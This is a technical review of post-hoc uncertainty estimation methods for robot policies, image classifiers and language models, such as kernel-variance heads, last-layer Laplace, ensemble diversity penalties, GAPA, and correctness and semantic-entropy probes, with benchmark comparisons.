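Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, attached kernel-variance heads to SmolVLA, a small model that learns from recorded demonstrations to control a robot arm using camera images, a written instruction and the arm's position. One head, KV-CTX, uses activations from the part of the model that processes images and text. Another, KV-DEC, uses activations from the part that produces movements. Both first whiten the activations, rescaling them so that all directions vary about equally and none dominates the distance. Fitting a head took one pass over about 1,500 stored starting situations and less than a second of further computation.

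The usual alternative is to train a second policy and measure how much the two disagree. The table compares the heads with two such scores, VFD and GU, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The correlation is high when the policy fails most on the tasks with the highest uncertainty. The success rates are from further training on 75 demonstrations selected with each score. Selecting demonstrations at random gave 54.7%.

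| Score | Policies needed | Correlation with failure, by task | Success after 75 requests | GPU-minutes to score 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 1 | 0.77 | 65.7% | 0.8 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | 0.75 | 61.8% | 8.9 |
| VFD | 2 | 0.75 | 61.9% | 38.8 |
| GU | 2 | 0.66 | 64.4% | 13.8 |

KV-CTX was nearly 50 times faster than VFD and did about as well. The differences in success rate are too small to rank the methods, since each comes from only three training runs. The kernel heads never requested the same demonstration twice, because storing a demonstration immediately lowers its score. VFD's 75 requests brought in only about 69 new demonstrations.

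The benchmark was an easy test. Keller and colleagues added a reference score that is just the number of demonstrations available for each task, and it had a correlation of 0.82, higher than any learned score. Before the extra training, the policy had demonstrations for three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts on those and almost always failed on the other seven, so any score that separates the two groups does well. Recognising which tasks the training covered is still useful, because nobody has a demonstration count for a new scene.

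Within a task, all the scores were poor at predicting which starting situations would lead to failure. After ten rounds of training on randomly chosen demonstrations, the AUROC was 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX and 0.55 for VFD. This is partly due to chance, since differences between repeated attempts from the same situation accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes.

The researchers therefore altered the images, the instructions and the robot's position within tasks. KV-DEC distinguished altered from unaltered situations with an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for KV-CTX and 0.80 for VFD. They also attached separate heads to each input. When the instruction named objects that were absent from the scene, the heads that read a single input scored 0.50, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. KV-DEC, which reads the combination, scored 1.00. But when the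 reported position of the robot's hand was wrong by 3 centimetres, the head on the position data scored 1.00 and KV-CTX scored 0.50.

### Why an unfamiliar input need not lead to failure

A kernel-variance head doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses a representation. If the representation is unusual only in a part that later layers ignore, the score is high but the output is unaffected. A low score doesn't guarantee success either, because every stored example scores near zero, even if the policy never learned to handle it.

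In the robot experiments, alterations that KV-DEC detected more strongly tended to reduce success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Among the alterations it detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

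The score also doesn't show whether asking for help would be useful. Keller and colleagues trained a second policy on altered situations to act as a supervisor. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original policy in none. When the main camera had moved, both did badly. When something hid the target object, the supervisor did 9 points worse than the original policy.

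Distance can predict error only weakly and still hold up on new data where stronger signals fail. *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that the average correlation between uncertainty and error fell from 0.438 on familiar data to 0.041 on two new datasets. On one of these, every detector labelled every sample as fake, so scores based on the outputs didn't vary. Distance in feature space was the only source of uncertainty that held up, but its correlation on familiar data was only 0.086, too low to be much use alone.

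Researchers don't agree on which kind of uncertainty a distance measures. Keller and colleagues treat distance between whitened features as a sign of missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) uses the whitened distance from the average representation to measure aleatoric uncertainty, because blur and occlusion push features away from the average. But a blurred photograph of a familiar object and a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar one may be equally far from the average. For epistemic uncertainty, the paper uses other statistics, such as how sparse the neighbourhood of a representation is, and it reports almost no correlation between the two scores (0.048). However, Kumar and colleagues chose the weights of the epistemic score partly to reduce that correlation, so the low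 value is weak evidence that the scores have separate causes.

### Last-layer Laplace

Another approach estimates how uncertain the head's own weights are. The last-layer Laplace approximation replaces the trained weights of a linear head with a Gaussian distribution centred on them. As *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains, its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If changing a weight raises the loss steeply, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. For a yes-or-no head, the Hessian is

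H = I/τ² + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the head's probability for training example i, and τ² is the variance that the weights would have without any data. The penalty on large weights sets τ². The variance of the logit for a new input is

v = φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x)

Suppose τ = 1 and there are 100 training examples, all with φ = (1, 0) and p = 0.5. Each adds 0.25 to the top left entry of H, so H has 26 and 1 on its diagonal. Another input with φ = (1, 0) gets a variance of 1/26, or about 0.04. An input with φ = (0, 1) gets a variance of 1, because the training examples give no information about the second weight.

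Accounting for uncertainty in the weights can correct a linear head's extreme confidence on unusually large activations. A common approximation divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, before converting it into a probability. In the earlier example, φ = (20, −10) gave a logit of 10.7 and a probability of 99.998%. If the covariance of the weights is 0.1 times the identity matrix, v is 50 and the probability falls to 91%.

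The method needs no retraining and, unlike an ensemble of linear heads that differ only in their seeds, captures the uncertainty from having few labels. A few examples add little to H, so the variance stays large. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a Gaussian describes the weights around only one solution and that the method ignores uncertainty about the features. The first limitation hardly matters for a linear head, because its training loss has only one minimum, but the second is more serious for a frozen backbone.

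### How heads on one representation converge

A last-layer ensemble trains several heads on the same frozen representation and usually scores their disagreement by mutual information. The backbone runs only once per input, so ten heads take little more compute than one. However, the heads often make nearly the same predictions. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) attributes this to their shared representation, labels and loss. Even heads that differ can express only part of the uncertainty. According to *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), they can disagree about how much to rely on a feature but not about which features to learn.

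Training whole networks separately doesn't always prevent this. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph networks had different weights but computed almost the same function, even on shifted data where their errors grew.

One remedy is to keep each head close to its random starting weights, as *RewardUQ* (2026) does for heads that predict the quality of a language model's replies. The heads then differ most where the labels constrain them least. But as in Young's linear models, how much they disagree depends partly on the scale of the starting weights.

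*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) compares two other remedies. The first penalises heads whose weight vectors point in similar directions. This made the weights almost orthogonal, but heads with orthogonal weights can still make identical predictions. Suppose every training representation has the form (a, a). Heads with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are orthogonal, yet both output 2a. They disagree only when the two coordinates differ, as in (1, −1), where they output 2 and −2.

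The second remedy acts on what the heads compute. Each head gets a small extra layer with D outputs. For N training examples, the outputs of all K heads form a matrix Z with N rows and KD columns, centred so that each column averages zero. The penalty is

(1/KD) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when every output has variance 1 and no two outputs are correlated. For two heads with one output each, both with variance 1, the penalty is 1 if the outputs are identical.

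The table compares ten heads of each kind with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The backbone is a small image network trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The unfamiliar images come from the other five classes (near) or show house numbers (far). Prediction variance, given in thousandths, measures disagreement on familiar images.

| Method | Prediction variance | ECE | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
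|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Ten full networks | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

With the compute of one backbone, the covariance penalty restored about 40% of the full ensemble's disagreement and closed a little under half of the calibration gap between the orthogonal heads and the full ensemble. But it made the heads worse at detecting unfamiliar images. A single network's highest class probability was the best score for detecting the house numbers.

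The penalty did help on stronger backbones. With 32 heads on a ResNet-18 that classifies 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.892 to 0.912 and reduced ECE from 0.044 to 0.008. Heads with the extra layer but no penalty reached an AUROC of only 0.758, so the gain came from the penalty. But the backbone's own highest class probability scored 0.909, and the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space scored 0.934. Calibration is therefore a stronger reason to use these heads on such a backbone than detecting unfamiliar inputs.

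When Gillis and Spadon increased the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 4, disagreement kept rising, but far-OOD AUROC fell to 0.833 and ECE rose to 0.206. On handwritten digits, the penalised heads disagreed about twice as much as ten full networks did. The penalty creates disagreement whether or not the training data allow different predictions, so the amount of disagreement doesn't measure how much knowledge is missing.

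### Changes that no member of the ensemble reads

Disagreement can also fail because all the members ignore the same evidence. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a simulated robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. Three small networks, trained on features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder, predicted the features of the next video frame. A separate probe converted the predictions into block positions so the researchers could measure the error in pixels.

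Under familiar conditions, disagreement tracked the error of one-step predictions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 and an AUROC of 0.80 for identifying the worst quarter of the predictions. The correlation fell to 0.22 when the networks predicted 15 steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, which is how a robot would use them to plan.

The researchers then changed the simulated world without retraining anything. The table shows the error and the disagreement as multiples of their values in the original world.

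| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between arm and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the networks were wrong much more often but agreed with each other more. A small classifier could detect the change from the features of three frames with an AUROC of 0.77. To find out whether the predictors used this information, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. The error changed by less than 3%, even though the sliding block was what the networks failed to predict.

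A likely reason is that the networks could fit the training data without using the block's earlier motion. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the arm touches it, so the current frame and the arm's action almost determine what happens next. More varied starting weights would probably not help, because nothing in the training data would make the members' predictions differ. Training with several levels of friction might fix this case but not other unforeseen changes.

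The study covers one simulated task, and its three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. But the motion test gave the same result on the published model, so short training doesn't explain why the predictors ignored motion.

### What a better backbone changes

The score from orthonormal certificates depends heavily on the backbone's features. The method learns, without labels, a set of orthogonal directions along which the representations of familiar inputs are close to zero. The score is the length of a new representation's component in those directions.

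On the small image network, this score had an AUROC of only 0.223 for separating house numbers from familiar images, meaning that house numbers usually scored as more familiar than images from the training classes. When Gillis and Spadon switched to a wide residual network, which raised classification accuracy from 82% to 93.5%, the AUROC rose to 0.792. The AUROC for the five held-out classes stayed near chance (0.454 and 0.523).

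Part of the remaining problem was the score itself, because long vectors tend to have large components in every direction. Suppose familiar inputs lie along the first axis and the certificate measures the second coordinate. A familiar representation of (8, 0.4) scores 0.4, while an unfamiliar one of (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.2. Dividing each score by the vector's length gives 0.05 and 0.71, so the unfamiliar input correctly scores higher. This correction raised the AUROC for held-out classes by 0.16 to 0.18 on all four backbones tested. But for house numbers on the wide residual network, it reduced the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.300, because it removed the differences in length that had distinguished them from familiar inputs.

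### Identical representations and feature collapse

Changing the head cannot fix feature collapse, because every head gives x and x′ the same score if φ(x) = φ(x′). Representations that are close but not identical cause nearly the same problem. With one stored example and λ = 0.01, a kernel-variance head assigns an uncertainty of only 0.02 to an input a tenth of a bandwidth from that example.

Ordinary training encourages this because preserving differences that don't affect the class doesn't improve classification. If the label depends only on x₁, a backbone can output x₁ alone, which gives the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) the same representation.

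Training a backbone together with a Gaussian process doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traced this to a term in the loss, the logarithm of the determinant of K + σ²I, where K is the matrix of similarities between training examples and σ² is the noise variance. For two examples with similarity k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². With σ² = 0.01, its logarithm is −0.26 when k = 0.5 and −3.2 when k = 0.99. This term is lower when the two representations are closer, so it pushes them together during training.

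### Distance-preserving training

The usual remedy is to train the backbone so that distances between representations stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents the representations of different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation.

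SNGP, introduced by Liu and colleagues, enforces this in networks with residual layers. Such a layer outputs x + f(x), its input plus a learned change. After each training step, SNGP applies spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights so that f stretches distances by at most a factor c. If c is below 1, the layer as a whole multiplies any distance by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. With c = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart are between 5 and 15 apart after one layer. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten layers the lower bound on their distance is about 0.01.

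SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process built from a fixed number of random cosine functions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that, in a region without data, this approximation's uncertainty was wide after training on a thousand examples, as it should be, but as narrow as near the data after training on a million. Because the number of functions is fixed, enough examples determine all the weights, which leaves little uncertainty for any input. The researchers' own method, DUE, keeps the spectral normalisation but uses a different approximation that doesn't have this problem.

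They also measured how well two earlier methods distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. The methods' AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.876 with an unconstrained backbone, and both rose to about 0.96 with a distance-preserving one. The distance-preserving backbone also had a different, more accurate architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

Later results suggest that preserving distances is not enough. When Gillis and Spadon added spectral normalisation and residual connections to their small network, far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.737 for heads with orthogonal weights but fell from 0.305 to 0.202 for the certificates. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses the method to prevent feature collapse.

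None of this helps someone who already has a frozen backbone, because the constraint has to act while the backbone learns. Rescaling the weights of a finished network would change its activations and predictions. Ordinary networks can't be relied on to meet the condition either. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a type of layer common in image networks, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks. Keller and colleagues left their robot policy unconstrained for this reason and assumed that its activations separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

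### Reading uncertainty at inner layers

Two inputs with the same final representation may still differ at an earlier layer. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GAPA (Gaussian Process Activations) that can use these differences. It measures distance from the training data at one or more inner layers and carries the resulting uncertainty forward to the output.

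GAPA works in three steps:

1. The backbone processes the training inputs once, and GAPA stores the values that enter the chosen layer's activation function.
2. For a new input, each unit in that layer gets a variance from the kernel-variance formula, based on the 50 nearest stored points. The unit's mean stays equal to its ordinary activation.
3. The remaining layers transform the variances along with the activations. A weight w multiplies a variance by w², and a nonlinear function multiplies it by the square of its slope.

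The backbone's point predictions don't change. The Gaussian process uses the original activation function as its prior mean, and the stored values match that function exactly, so conditioning on them doesn't shift the mean.

A small example shows how this gets around collapsed features. Suppose the layer has two units, the only stored point is (1, 0), the bandwidth is 1, and λ = 0.01. The rest of the network doubles the first activation and ignores the second. A familiar input at (1, 0) and an unfamiliar one at (1, 3) then both give an output of 2, so no head on the final layer can distinguish them. But GAPA measures distance using both units, so the variance of the first unit is 0.01 for the familiar input and nearly 1 for the unfamiliar one. Doubling the activation quadruples its variance, which makes the output variances about 0.04 and 4. If the second unit really is irrelevant, however,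 the higher variance is a false alarm.

Bergna and colleagues tested GAPA on image classifiers and a language model. With a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, GAPA detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.885 for the backbone alone, 0.895 for last-layer Laplace and 0.901 for SNGP. A Laplace method that covers more of the network came closest, at 0.928, but took 273 seconds to process the test images, compared with 2.9 for GAPA. On a deeper network, that method scored slightly higher than GAPA (0.960 against 0.953).

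A head can leave the predicted classes unchanged and still worsen calibration. On handwritten digits, averaging over the uncertainty added by the faster version of GAPA raised ECE from the original network's 0.005 to 0.016, but greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar images.

For the language model, Llama-3.2-3B, the task was to distinguish Wikipedia text from other web pages. GAPA stored activations from Wikipedia text only. With at least about 1,000 stored points, it did better than any uniform rescaling of the model's logits, even one chosen on the test data. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance, and its estimated Hessian was close to zero. The Hessian may be close to zero because the model predicts most tokens with high confidence, which makes p(1 − p) tiny, so each training example adds almost nothing to H.

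GAPA worked best at late layers of the language model and noticeably worse at middle layers, so reading further from the output is not always better. GAPA can also take a lot of memory, since storing 100,000 points of 3,072 two-byte numbers takes about 600 MB per layer.

Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that Llama had probably seen plenty of web pages like those in the test during its own training. The pages were unfamiliar only compared with the stored Wikipedia text. Similarly, when a backbone's training data are unavailable, the score from any distance-based head measures distance from whatever examples someone chose to store.

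## Heads that predict whether a language model is right

A distance-based head does not use information about whether the backbone's answers are right. Given a set of questions with reference answers, we can check a language model's answers and train a correctness head to predict whether they are right. Without reference answers, we can instead train a head to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times, or to predict a larger language model's confidence on the same text.

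The targets often disagree, so a head's score means different things depending on which one it learned. The table gives four typical cases.

| Question | Small model's answer | Semantic entropy | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | Right | Low | Confident |
| Obscure fact that only the larger model has learned | Usually wrong | High | Confident |
| Popular misconception that both models repeat | Wrong | Low | Confident |
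| "Name a river in Europe" | Right | High | Unsure |

A perfect correctness head would flag the obscure fact and the misconception. A perfect semantic entropy head would miss the misconception and flag the river question, even though every answer to it is right. A head trained on the larger model's confidence can separate the obscure fact from the river question, but it would score the misconception like a well-known fact.

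### Correctness heads on familiar questions

New methods for correctness heads often change the head's input, the training questions and the labels all at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *From Signals to Transfer*. They used five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, with about 1,000 questions from each. The head was linear in most experiments, and its input was one of 19 features of the model's answer.

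The table shows six of these features. The results on familiar data are averages over all five models, while those on new data are for Qwen3-8B alone. A new task has a different answer format, such as multiple choice instead of short answers.

| Input to the head | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new dataset, same task | AUROC, new task | ECE, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 | 0.227 |
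| Activations, last layer and token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.216 |
| Share of attention on the question | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 | 0.208 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 | 0.185 |
| Internal variance (three numbers) | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.154 |
| Covariance determinant (one number) | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.298 |

On familiar data, raw activations and attention patterns were among the best inputs. Joining the activations of every layer into one long vector gave 0.809, slightly less than averaging them, possibly because the head then had many more weights to fit from about 800 training answers. A multilayer head with 32 hidden units improved the results for weak inputs, such as single numbers, but added little for activations and attention.

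On Qwen3-8B, heads improved only modestly when trained on more than 128 to 256 graded answers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had needed about 1,000 to beat simpler confidence estimates. Longer texts may require more labels. When Srey and colleagues trained heads to judge single claims in biographies, doubling the labels from 128 to 256 still raised AUROC from 0.724 to 0.782.

### New tasks

The inputs that did best on familiar data lost most of their advantage on a new task. The attention head fell to 0.547, barely better than guessing, and the head on averaged activations fell to 0.640. Internal variance stayed at 0.746.

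Internal variance compresses the whole answer into three numbers, which gives the head little room to learn the peculiarities of one dataset. One number is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The other two measure how much the activations differ between layers, in direction and in overall spread. The direction measure scales each layer's vector to length 1, averages the vectors and subtracts the length of the average from 1. For example, if two layers' vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the result is 0.29. If both vectors had the same direction, the result would be 0.

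Compression doesn't guarantee that a head will transfer to new tasks, however. Srey and colleagues list the ten highest token probabilities among the inputs that transfer better, but these fell to 0.588. The covariance determinant did better on new tasks than on familiar data, but this may be luck, because a head with a single input can learn only a threshold and which side of it means "right", and heads trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite sides. On Gemma-3-12B, the broad pattern was similar, but the ranking of the inputs changed substantially.

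*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also found that a compressed input transfers better. A head trained on activations fell from an AUROC of 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on unfamiliar data, while a head trained on the entropy of the model's attention patterns fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Attention entropy also reached 0.74 on unfamiliar data without a trained head, so training did not improve the result there.

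How well a head transfers depends on how much the new data differ from its training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 heads and tested them under increasingly large changes. They measured how much average answer quality improves, compared with declining at random, when the answers a head ranks as most doubtful are declined. A head's score is this improvement as a share of what a perfect ranking would achieve. If declining at random leaves answers with an average quality of 60, a perfect ranking leaves 90, and the head's ranking leaves 75, the head scores 0.5. A head that ranks answers no better than chance scores 0.

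The table gives the scores of a multilayer head on Llama-3.1-8B for datasets with short answers.

| Training data | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mix of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

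The choices of layer and token each made a modest difference on familiar data and a large one elsewhere. Averaged over two models, a head on the mean of the answer's tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data, and a head on the last token scored 0.57. On a different task, the first scored 0.25 and the second 0.09. Tests on familiar data alone would therefore give no reason to prefer the mean. With long answers, the middle-layer head fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data.

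The activations still contain information about correctness on new data, since a linear head trained separately on each dataset worked well. The relation between the activations and correctness changes between datasets, so labels from the new task are likely to help more than a more elaborate head.

The two studies' results differ on whether larger heads transfer worse. In the biography experiment of Srey and colleagues, a multilayer head trained on 128 labels did slightly better than a linear one on more biographies of the same kind (0.737 against 0.724), but worse on eight other sets of texts (0.572 against 0.608). Stacey and colleagues found that most types of head transferred about equally well, although linear heads could be much less robust, depending on how they were trained. The studies used different inputs, labels and training procedures, so neither result supports a general rule.

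Srey and colleagues also tested a harder kind of transfer, from short benchmark answers, on which they trained the heads, to single claims from long texts about subjects such as books, cities and films. Internal variance scored modestly at best, but it clearly beat last-layer activations on Qwen3-8B (0.681 against 0.577) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.660 against 0.551). On Gemma-3-12B the two were nearly equal (0.591 against 0.587).

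One remedy is to combine a correctness head with a distance measure. Stacey and colleagues shifted weight from the head to the probability the model had assigned to its answer as the answer's representation got further from the training data. With short answers, this combination scored 0.66 on familiar data. For the three largest changes in the data, it scored 0.57, the same as the answer's probability alone, so the head in effect had no influence there.

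### Who decides that an answer is right

A correctness head learns to predict the labels, including their mistakes. The automatic labeling method that takes the least compute counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. It would mark "America" as wrong if the reference is "the United States". AlignScore, a trained model, instead estimates whether the two texts are factually consistent. A large language model can also judge the answer.

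Srey and colleagues compared each method with a human grader on 100 answers from each of three datasets. The table shows how often each method agreed with the grader.

| Labelling method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (Rouge-L) | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On SciQ, a set of science questions, word-overlap labels matched the human's only slightly more than half the time. Heads trained on the language-model judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. This comparison favours them because the same judge labelled the test answers, but its labels closely matched the human's, which suggests that most of the advantage is real.

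For long answers, the choice of labels can decide whether a head appears to work. Stacey and colleagues trained one head on AlignScore labels and another on a language model's labels, then tested both against AlignScore on familiar data. The heads scored 0.69 and 0.66 respectively on short answers, but 0.39 and −0.08 on long ones. The second head looked useless on long answers when judged by AlignScore, though heads both trained and tested on the language model's labels did much better.

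Language models can also be poor judges. When Srey and colleagues checked claims about books, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled every claim in the sample as true. They switched to GPT-5.4 mini for long texts, and it judged about nine in ten such claims true. With so many true claims, a judge that always answers "true" can agree with a human most of the time, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini's kappa was 0.

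The instructions given to the language model also affect how well correctness heads work, because they change the model's activations. Asking for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally made the heads worse on multiple-choice questions, even though the answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning partly restored the heads' performance. On a set of mathematics problems, it improved both Gemma's answers and the heads' performance.

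### Good ranking with unreliable probabilities

Srey and colleagues found that the input that ranked answers best was not the best calibrated. Averaged activations had the highest AUROC on familiar data (0.828) but a calibration error of 0.227. Internal variance ranked answers less well but had a lower calibration error of 0.154. A head that used distances from the representations of correct answers had an AUROC of 0.648 and a calibration error of 0.624.

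A head can become less well calibrated on a new task, even if it ranks answers just as well, because the model is right less often. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested Ministral-8B on general trivia, where it answered 71.5% of questions correctly, and on medical questions, where it answered 23.3% correctly. Suppose a head trained on the trivia gives an answer a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1. The average odds for the trivia are 2.5 to 1, so the information in the activations has multiplied the odds by about 3.6. The average odds for the medical questions are 0.3 to 1. If the activations are equally informative there, the correct odds are 3.6 × 0.3, or about 1.1 to 1, which is a probability of 52%. A head that still outputs 90% can rank the medical answers well, but its confidence is 38 points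 too high.

Choosing a threshold directly avoids relying on the probabilities. Phillips and colleagues used 150 questions to find the threshold that kept the share of wrong answers, among those given, at or below a target. They measured the gap between this share and the target on test questions, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. For Qwen3-4B on biomedical questions, the correctness head had an AUROC of 0.709 and missed the target by 39 points on average. A semantic entropy head had a lower AUROC, 0.622, but missed by 25 points.

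Part of the difficulty is that few answers pass a strict threshold. If only 20 of the 150 pass, one wrong answer gives an error rate of 5%. The measure also uses the model's overall error rate when no answer passes, which raises the figures. But a good AUROC can't guarantee that a system will meet its target, because AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while a strict threshold depends only on the answers with the highest confidence.

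Formal guarantees have a similar limit. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) points out that guarantees for a robot's failure detector don't formally apply to unseen tasks, because the new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration data.

### Semantic entropy

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times. It gives "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital of France is Paris" three times. The entropy over these wordings is 1.57 bits, which suggests considerable uncertainty. But all ten answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy is 0. Now suppose five answers mean Rome, three mean Naples and two mean Berlin. The semantic entropy is

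0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 1.49 bits

To group the answers, a separate language model checks whether two answers imply each other. Implementations differ in which model they use, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, notes this about its own implementation.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's outputs vary in meaning rather than wording. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) acknowledge in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* that it combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

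Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times the computation of giving one. Ciosek and colleagues reduce this by using the probability the model assigned to each sampled answer. Counting meanings in a single sample always gives an entropy of 0. But if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05, whereas a probability of 0.1 allows for many other meanings. Their estimator detected false answers as well as the original method with 59% as many samples.

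### Semantic entropy probes compared with correctness heads

Once trained, a head can avoid repeated sampling. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, computed the semantic entropy of many questions from ten samples each and labelled each value high or low, using the cutoff that made the values within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a linear head to predict the label from the model's activations, either for a single answer or at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Training requires questions but no correct answers.

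The heads predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest scores are less impressive than they look, because the BioASQ dataset contains many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these can have few different meanings, so semantic entropy tends to be low, and a head could score well just by recognising the type of question.

To test whether the heads tracked the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell by 73%. The head's predictions also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. This is good evidence that the head doesn't depend on the topic of the question alone. But the passage also makes the question easier, so a head that measures difficulty would react the same way.

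On familiar tasks, semantic entropy heads and correctness heads were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. Average differences in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of correctness heads to 2.8 points in favour of semantic entropy heads. On tasks left out of training, semantic entropy heads were better for every model tested, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

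Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better transfer. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so its activations may encode it more directly than correctness, which also depends on facts outside the model. The second is that correctness heads may learn cues specific to the training data, such as which subjects the model is good at. They found that heads predicted semantic entropy more accurately than correctness, which supports the first reason. The yes-or-no questions may also explain that result, because a question's format helps predict its semantic entropy but does little to predict whether the answer is right.

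Phillips and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers when the heads were trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Correctness head | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
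| Semantic entropy head | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |

Correctness heads did better on two datasets and equally well on the third. Phillips and colleagues did not test new tasks, so this result doesn't contradict the advantage on new tasks reported in 2024.

They did find that semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. On trivia, Qwen3-4B gave ten answers with the same meaning to many questions, and a substantial number of these unanimous answers were wrong, but semantic entropy is 0 for all of them. The correctness head gave them a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy, and combining the two gave 0.910.

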